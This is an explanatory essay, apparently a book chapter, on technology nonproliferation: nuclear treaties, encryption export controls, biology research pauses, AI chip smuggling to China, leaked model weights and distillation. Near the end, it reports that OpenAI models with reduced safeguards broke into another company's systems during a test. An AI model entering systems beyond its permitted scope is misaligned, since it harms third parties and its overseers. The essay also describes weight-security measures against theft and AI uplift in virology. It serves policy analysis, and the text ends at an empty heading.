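The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It is a bargain between the countries that had tested a nuclear bomb by the start of 1967 and everyone else. The countries in the first group (the United States, the Soviet Union, now Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promise never to acquire the weapons and to accept inspections. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and can expect help with it, as under Atoms for Peace. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

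The inspections resemble an audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then visit, measure the material, compare it with the records, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it. This works well for declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared sites. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted it.

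The treaty also lets members enrich uranium and extract plutonium for peaceful purposes. A government can therefore come close to a bomb legally and then withdraw on three months' notice. Suppliers try to close this gap by not selling the most sensitive plants. In 1974 a group of exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections of them. After India's nuclear test that year, the main exporters began meeting in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Like CoCom, it leaves each government to police its own companies.

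A. Q. Khan showed how to get around these rules by buying components. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with stolen plans and a list of the firms that made the parts, which was just as useful. The early export rules covered complete enrichment equipment much better than its components, many of which had other uses. Pakistan's agents ordered components from European companies, often through intermediaries, and some of the companies were keen to sell.

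From the late 1980s Khan used the same contacts to sell to other countries. His network had parts made in places with weak export controls, such as Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. Libya ordered an entire enrichment plant. A ship was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003 when American and British intelligence had it diverted to Italy, and in December Libya gave up its programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. That April the UN Security Council ordered every country to control exports of such goods.

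Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used what the country had bought, and thinks it would have depended on Khan for every skill it lacked. Iran got much further, starting with Khan's designs and parts and eventually running thousands of working centrifuges, but this took about twenty years, and inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies watched much of the later work. Controls on materials also fail, but more slowly than secrecy does. Fuchs could hand over a bomb design at a single meeting, while Khan's customers had to import machinery for years, and every shipment was a chance to catch them.

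### Why there are only nine

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Scholars disagree about why so few countries have nuclear weapons.

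A shortage of nuclear material explains some of the failures to build a bomb. Libya never learned to make any, and neither Iraq in the 1980s nor Syria in the 2000s got far enough before bombs or inspectors ended their efforts. It can't explain why Japan, which owns tonnes of plutonium from its power programme, and Germany have no nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist who reviewed the question in Asterisk, counts about two dozen countries that keep some of the necessary capability as a hedge.

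Superpower pressure stopped some countries that could have built nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea drop the purchase of a French plutonium plant and made Taiwan stop similar work. The Soviet Union held back its allies in Eastern Europe. But American pressure failed with Israel and Pakistan, and with North Korea, which had little American trade or aid to lose.

Security guarantees gave allies a reason not to build nuclear weapons. A country under American or Soviet protection could deter an attack without its own bomb, and risked losing that protection if it built one. West Germany and Japan fit this explanation well, but Britain and France built bombs despite belonging to NATO, and Sweden seriously studied a bomb and gave it up without joining any alliance. The effect of guarantees is also hard to separate from that of pressure, because the United States usually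 offered protection and made threats in the same conversations.

Robichaud's main explanation is that most governments didn't want nuclear weapons. Most never started a weapons programme, and most of those that did stopped. He thinks the treaty helped by making it normal not to build the weapons, and by letting each country show its neighbours that it wasn't racing them. This fits more countries than any other explanation, but it explains less than it appears to, because whether a government wants a bomb depends partly on how difficult and risky it is to build one. A bomb that would take ten years and bring sanctions or an air raid is less tempting than one that could be ready in a year.

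Controls on material have helped make a bomb harder to build. All nine nuclear-armed states have made their own plutonium or enriched uranium, and none is known to have bought the material for its arsenal ready-made. The plants take years to build and are difficult to hide, which gives other governments time to threaten, bargain or offer protection. Secrecy also delayed other countries at first, when few people outside the Manhattan Project knew how to make a bomb. But the Soviet Union overcame it in four years, and by 1967 it may have added little more than the three years that a few young physicists needed to design a bomb. Controlling material has done more than secrecy to limit the spread of the bomb, though it would have done much less if most countries had badly wanted one.

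### The complaint of the countries without bombs

Many poorer countries have complained since the 1960s that the treaty makes inequality permanent, because it lets countries that had nuclear weapons by a certain date keep them and forbids them to everyone else. Indian officials have called this "nuclear apartheid". The treaty's promise of disarmament has no deadline, and the United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. Poorer members also see the suppliers' rules as a way around the treaty's promise of peaceful technology, since exporters decline to sell it to them. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which had never signed the treaty, from its main restriction, which gave countries that had kept their promises for decades reason to question what they had gained.

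Defenders of the treaty answer that the countries without bombs gain the most from it. If it collapsed, they argue, more countries would have nuclear weapons, more would have nuclear-armed neighbours, and the poorest could least afford to keep up. Bolivia would still not be the equal of the United States. Latin American governments reached this conclusion before the treaty existed. After the Cuban missile crisis, Mexico led negotiations for a ban on nuclear weapons throughout Latin America. Governments began signing it in 1967, and all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined.

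This is a good argument for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but it does not excuse the countries that already have them. The number of warheads has fallen sharply, to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals. In 2017 a group of 122 countries, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, voted at the United Nations to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed country has signed it.

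## Restricting published knowledge: ciphers and viruses

A cipher is a method of scrambling messages so that outsiders can't read them. Unlike a nuclear bomb, it needs no scarce material, and anyone with a computer can use one. Biologists need a laboratory and some skill to work with a virus, but they can email its genetic sequence around the world in seconds. Governments have tried to restrict both kinds of knowledge, usually when somebody had already published it or was about to.

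### Ciphers on the munitions list

After the Second World War hardly anyone except soldiers, diplomats and spies used serious encryption, so the United States put all of it on the same export list as weapons. Diffie and Landau (2005) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a company needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Officials could refuse even if that customer could buy something just as good elsewhere. The rule suited the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and advised on the licences. Diffie and Landau were not neutral, since both worked for a computer company that sold its products abroad.

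Older ciphers required two people to agree on a secret key before they could write to each other. In 1975 and 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman found a way around this, called public-key cryptography. Van Oorschot traces its effects in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*. Each person has two related keys. One works like an open padlock that she hands out freely, so anyone can lock a message to her, and only her other key can open it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon published a practical version, in which the padlock is the product of two large prime numbers. To open it, a spy would have to work out the two primes, which would take impossibly long. Mathematicians working for British intelligence had discovered the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret, but the academics reinvented them without any leak.

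The NSA first tried to restrict the research itself. In the late 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group might break the export laws. The group consulted Stanford's lawyers and went ahead. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor, but the order did not last. The NSA then hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing, similar to the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons, but the committee proposed only that researchers show the agency their papers voluntarily. These voluntary reviews began in 1980, and by 1996 the NSA had asked for just a few changes.

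### What a 40-bit key was worth

Export licences gave the government more influence than its attempts to restrict research did. A cipher's key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992 the NSA made a deal with the software industry that made it easy to export certain ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise.

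In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to read a message encrypted to this standard in eight days. The following January an MIT student did the same, also in eight days, with a single $83,000 computer that could have tried every possible key in 15 days. The same machine would have needed up to 2,700 years to find a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own standard for unclassified data.

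A cipher that an amateur can break in a week may still frustrate an intelligence agency. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. The agency can record every encrypted message if there are only a few, but if most messages are encrypted, even weakly, it has no quick way to choose which ones to record.

The limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting a separate version for home customers was expensive. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but most Americans used the weaker one because they could download it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with some effort. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and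 Rogoyski, 2026) describes a similar problem from June 2026. The US government required licences before foreigners could use two AI models, and the developer withdrew the models from everyone because it could not quickly separate out its foreign users.

The controls did little to stop anyone who was determined to have a strong cipher, but they kept convenient products off the market. By March 1996 a survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, anyone with an internet connection could download good ciphers, and the major powers made their own. But the National Research Council concluded that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption. Few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in, and most people use whatever comes with the program. The council added that most Americans did not use encryption either, so some of the delay was probably due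 to lack of interest.

### A program printed as a book

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon turned up abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a computer file. The export rules treated the same text on a disk as a munition, but the government did not challenge the book, presumably because the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, so clearly covers books.

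In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach. Its Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, far stronger than the exportable ciphers, but federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into two parts, for authorised wiretaps. AT&T had announced a telephone that the police could not tap the year before, and officials wanted to forestall a mass market in such phones. Nearly all the written comments on the plan opposed it. The government made Clipper a voluntary standard anyway in February 1994, but few adopted it. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. Foreign customers also objected to American agencies holding the keys.

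### What the courts did and did not decide

Court rulings did not end the controls, though popular accounts sometimes credit judges with doing so. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in February 1995 because he needed a licence to publish a cipher he had written. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel became the first judge to rule that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment in April 1996. In August 1997 she found the licensing rules unconstitutional, but she suspended her order while the government appealed.

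In May 1999 an appeal panel upheld her decision by two to one. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules made scientists get permission before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. That September the appeal court decided to rehear the case before more judges, and an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first. The case went back to Patel, who ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing, the personal stake needed to sue.

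Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook in print but would need a licence for an electronic version that contained the software. In April 2000 another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules. It said that national security can outweigh free speech, and that the evidence so far did not settle whether it did in this case. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

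The two cases left a ruling that source code is protected speech, which is binding in the four states that Martin's court covers. Neither case left an appeal ruling that bars the government from requiring a licence to export source code, and the Supreme Court never considered the question.

### Why the government gave way

The risk of losing in court put some pressure on the government, but commercial pressure probably mattered more. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists the steps by which the government relaxed its controls. In late 1996 the president moved civilian encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's list, with easier terms for banks and for products that let the authorities recover the key. In 1998 the administration allowed exports of 56-bit encryption more generally. That July a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation,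 broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys and saw no reason to accept shorter ones, since longer keys cost no more to use.

By 1999 a bill to relax the controls had passed all five House committees that considered it. On September 16 Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, announced that the administration would change the rules itself. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a technical review. Programmers could post open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, online if they emailed the government a link or a copy. Foreign governments could buy retail products freely, but other sales to them still needed a licence, and bans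 on seven countries stayed in place.

Diffie and Landau give several other reasons for the retreat. Loose groups of programmers around the world were writing open-source software, so officials often had no manufacturer to hold responsible. European governments had learned that an American-led network was intercepting commercial communications, and they no longer wanted to help keep encryption weak. The US military wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but the rules discouraged companies from making that software secure enough.

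Diffie and Landau judge that the controls prevented the widespread use of encryption for forty of their fifty years. However, few people outside government wanted encryption for most of that time. The weak export ciphers also outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported them and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

### Biologists pause their own experiments

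Biologists have sometimes restricted their own research before governments did. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the risks. The group had no power to enforce this, but researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that might be more dangerous. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into rules for its grant holders. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the work began to look safer than people had feared.

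Berg had several advantages over Szilard, whose pact among nuclear physicists failed in 1939. He was a leading figure in the field, he was asking scientists to delay a few experiments, not to keep results secret, and the laboratories that complied depended on funders who supported him. But the pause did not bind a government willing to cheat. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning biological weapons, but at the time of the pause it was building up a secret biological weapons programme that would use the new methods.

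### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

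The US government asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to read both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not compel the journals, but they were willing to wait if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year.

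Nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively. The government had no system for deciding who should receive them. Export controls do not cover published research, but they might have covered the withheld parts, so an American scientist could have needed a licence to tell a foreign health ministry what to look for. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing in full.

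On March 30 the board reversed itself after seeing revised versions of the papers and hearing Fouchier explain that his virus was less deadly to laboratory animals than many readers had assumed. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government, however, treated Fouchier's paper as an export of dual-use technology and required him to get a licence before sending the final version to *Science*. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

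The board reversed its advice after judging different texts and learning how hard it was to withhold part of a paper, so its December advice may still have been right. That advice also came late, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011.

Many officials concluded that such work should be reviewed before it starts. The United States stopped funding some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017 and announced a broader review system in 2024. On May 5, 2025, the day before that system was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger harmful traits, until the new policy was ready. It also ended funding for such research in countries like China and Iran. The White House missed the deadline, though the NIH had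 by then suspended dozens of projects.

### When the most optimistic laboratory decides

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds, and the bird flu dispute involved at least three. The first was the detailed results, which someone might follow. The second was the idea that the virus could be adapted in this way, which Fouchier had already announced. The third was the attention the board drew to the papers by asking for redaction, which signalled that they could help a terrorist. The American government had drawn attention to the hydrogen bomb article in a similar way by suing *The Progressive*.

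Withholding information is also harder when several groups have it, because any one of them can publish it even if the others stay silent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories have each made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each judges the danger independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 percent.

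The chance of a mistake would fall to about 26 percent if a laboratory published only when at least one other agreed, and to far below 1 percent if a majority had to agree. Bostrom and his colleagues therefore suggested that someone in this position should give weight to the others' silence and sometimes defer to them.

But if any laboratory can veto publication, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking a beneficial result harmful, a veto will suppress the result 65 percent of the time. The example also assumes that the laboratories make mistakes independently. If they all read the same misleading paper, they may all make the same mistake, and then neither a vote nor deference will help much.

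### What silence costs

One argument for publishing is that outsiders can find mistakes only in work they can see. When the National Research Council looked at foreign encryption products in 1996, it found one whose manual allowed a key of a single character, and it had no reason to think American products were better on average. Secrecy also makes honest work look suspicious. In the 1970s the NSA persuaded IBM to change the cipher that became the government standard, and many people suspected sabotage. One change, a shorter key, did weaken the cipher, but some of the others protected it against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about.

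Dangerous information is often also useful for defence. A health official who knows which changes make a flu virus more threatening can look for them in samples from farms, although scientists disagree about how well this works. If the information is going to spread anyway, delaying publication may hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders have more people to inform.

Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, measured some of the harm caused by secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The inventors could not disclose their inventions or apply for patents abroad, and the office stopped processing the applications. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war, so Gross could compare how inventions and companies fared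 afterwards according to how much the orders had affected them.

Gross found that the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, but they also made the inventions harder to bring to market and reduced later work that built on them. Companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. Part of the shift may have been in what companies chose to patent rather than in what they invented. The study cannot show how much the enemy would have gained from open patents, but it does show that a few years of secrecy can discourage research for much longer.

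### Instructions without a teacher

Publishing a method does less harm if readers can't carry it out. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that written instructions alone were seldom enough to produce a weapon. When the Soviet Union set up an anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, its staff had documents from an existing military plant, but they still needed years, and help from experienced people from other sites, to make the process work. Living organisms vary and respond to small changes in how people handle them, so staff had to learn much of the work in person.

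The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientifically trained members and several years to work on biological weapons. Yet when it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it killed no one, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses management, arguing that secrecy within a programme keeps its scientists from learning from each other and that frightened or divided staff hide their failures. These cases are few, and a successful secret programme might be missing from the record, but they fit what happened with stolen spinning machines and bomb designs.

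An AI model may weaken this barrier because a user can describe what went wrong and get advice on what to try next, which a thief with a blueprint cannot do. In April 2025 the research group SecureBio published a test of practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities.

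An AI that gives experts good advice cannot necessarily turn beginners into experts. In the summer of 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they attempted harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

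So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models it tested were from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. Chatbots can't give a student manual skill, but they may help her work out which of her mistakes mattered. A trained biologist who lacks one skill may gain more from such help than a beginner who lacks all of them. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not replace a teacher for beginners, but weak evidence about what current ones do for people with some training.

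Some researchers want to limit what biological AI models can learn. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model it released in February 2025. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the published model further on such viruses. In February 2026 a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five levels. Most data would stay open, and the strictest limits would apply to data from which a model could learn how to make a virus more dangerous. Such limits can work only for data that laboratories have not yet released, because people around the world already have copies of the public databases.

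## How AI capabilities escape their developers

The viral data that some biologists want to withhold is one ingredient of an AI model. Governments and companies put much more effort into guarding the chips that train the model, the resulting weights, the engineers' methods and the answers customers receive. Chips are shipped as physical goods, while anyone with an account can get answers over the internet, so no single safeguard can protect them all.

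### Which chips China may buy

Before 2022, American controls mostly covered chipmaking machinery and sales to particular buyers, such as the Chinese company Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for all chips above certain performance levels, and it tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold China the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within the limits. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began to require a licence for that chip too, in April 2025. The United States relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted the imports, presumably to help its own chipmakers.

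In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is stronger than the H20 but older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Under a rule issued the following January, officials review exports of chips up to the H200's level case by case instead of presuming refusal. The seller must show that the export will not leave American customers short, that the Chinese buyer has screening procedures, and that the chips have passed independent tests in the United States. The think tank IFP estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

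By May 2026, U.S. officials had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. These figures come from government records that a House committee released, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark the chips as approved but not shipped, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The figures are therefore good evidence of what the U.S. government was willing to let companies sell, but they don't show what China received.

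The Brussels Act of 1890 let traders sell older weapons while colonial armies kept the newest. Selling older technology earns the supplier some money and keeps the customer from turning to a competitor. But a company can make up for slower AI chips by buying more of them and paying for more electricity, so the number of chips sold matters as much as which model is sold.

The American rule on rented chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster explain that it applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides customers from China and other embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.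 Officials also fear that traders in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand send advanced chips on to China, so the rule requires licences for sending such chips to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first started with exporters, using indictments and press investigations that described chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s as diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a middle estimate of 530,000. The second method used the number of dealers in China and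 how many chips each seemed to sell, and gave a middle estimate of 700,000.

Two cases involve most of the diverted or missing chips. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of equipment to a company that was passing it on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

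The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect. Suppose listed chips equal to 150,000 H100s reached China. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, roughly Epoch AI's middle guess, the total is 600,000. If they detect 80 percent, it is below 190,000, and if they detect 10 percent, it is 1.5 million.

Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats as consistent with smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered them patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit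 trade, concluded from Chinese government records and other data that Chinese universities and research institutes probably also acquire restricted Nvidia chips directly.

If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, smuggling added about 50 percent to the computing power China got from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips provided only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the same figures imply that China had about 9 percent in total. Smuggled chips could cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would hardly pay that much if they could easily get the chips another way, so the controls seem to have kept chips scarce in China, though they did not stop them from getting in. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies used in other countries by renting them, which was generally legal at the time.

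### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

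Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules and could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain. In an interview with House investigators two days earlier, Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' own summary, described in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

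Huang's testimony is strong evidence that chips are smuggled, because he had a commercial reason to deny it, but it is little help in estimating how many. As in the Toshiba case, the seller has little financial reason to look hard at a large customer, because it keeps the revenue while its country bears the harm from a diverted chip. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight".

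### Leaked and stolen weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its new language model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a copy on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them. In July Meta published the weights of the next version itself. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French developer, similarly leaked the weights of one of Mistral's older models.

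Both leaks began with people who had permission to use the file. The public record seems to include no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer may not notice that someone has copied a file.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security for weights. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the second professional hackers who go after easy targets, and the third criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fourth is meant to stop routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth their top-priority operations. RAND recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored computers and giving fewer people access to them. It judged that developers could not yet achieve the fifth level and would need government help to do so.

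A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. The limit works because the weight files are large. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 terabytes. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying the file out would take 32 days, which gives security staff time to notice.

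AI is also making break-ins easier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and wrongly believed it had isolated the test from the outside world. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test, because the models were doing what they had been told to do. Developers now have to secure their weights against thieves with such tools and against their own models, although the models in this test were not stealing weights.

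American export law adds little protection, and licence requirements wouldn't stop theft in any case. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export some weights, but the government never enforced it, and the rule of November 2026 removed the category. The government can still restrict a particular model by order, as it did in June 2026.

### Engineers and their methods

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. Many described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. While still at Google, Ding was secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but it is much less clear how useful the files were to anyone in China.

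Hackers can also steal written descriptions of methods. In 2024, *The New York Times* reported that in early 2023 a hacker had gained access to an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, but not to the systems where the company builds its models.

Much more knowledge leaves legally when people change jobs. California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers at rival companies pay packages that reportedly exceeded $100 million. At that price a company is presumably paying for experience as well as talent, including knowledge of which approaches the rival has tried without success. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so a company without that knowledge would have to repeat many of them at great expense.

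The leading laboratories also publish less than they used to. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In March 2023 OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and methods out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. An internal Google memo from 2023 had already leaked. In the memo, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, an employee argued that the company had "no moat", meaning nothing to keep competitors from catching up.

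A skilled competitor may be able to reproduce a method after learning only that it works, as Galileo did with the telescope. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed few details and hid the model's full reasoning from customers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published an account of the training. DeepSeek may also have trained on answers from American models, so the episode does not show how much it could have achieved from the news alone.

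### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model, the teacher, a large number of questions and saves its answers. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to produce the same answers. During this training the student predicts each word of the teacher's answer from the words before it, and receives a penalty:

penalty = −log(p)

Here p is the probability that the student gave the word the teacher used. If the student gave that word 50 percent, the penalty is about 0.7, and if it gave only 1 percent, the penalty is about 4.6. The training program adds up the penalties and adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the total. After enough examples, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, even on questions that neither model was trained on.

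This is cheaper than developing the same skill from scratch. The teacher's developer may have paid for thousands of failed attempts before the model found a good way to solve a problem, but the student is trained only on the solution. The student learns more from each answer if its training data includes the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, or the probabilities the teacher assigned to other possible words. Developers usually keep the probabilities and much of the reasoning private, partly for this reason.

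An early example combined two kinds of leak. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model cost less than $600 to make and, in their own small test, followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model, although it was much weaker in other ways. Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

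### The American accusations

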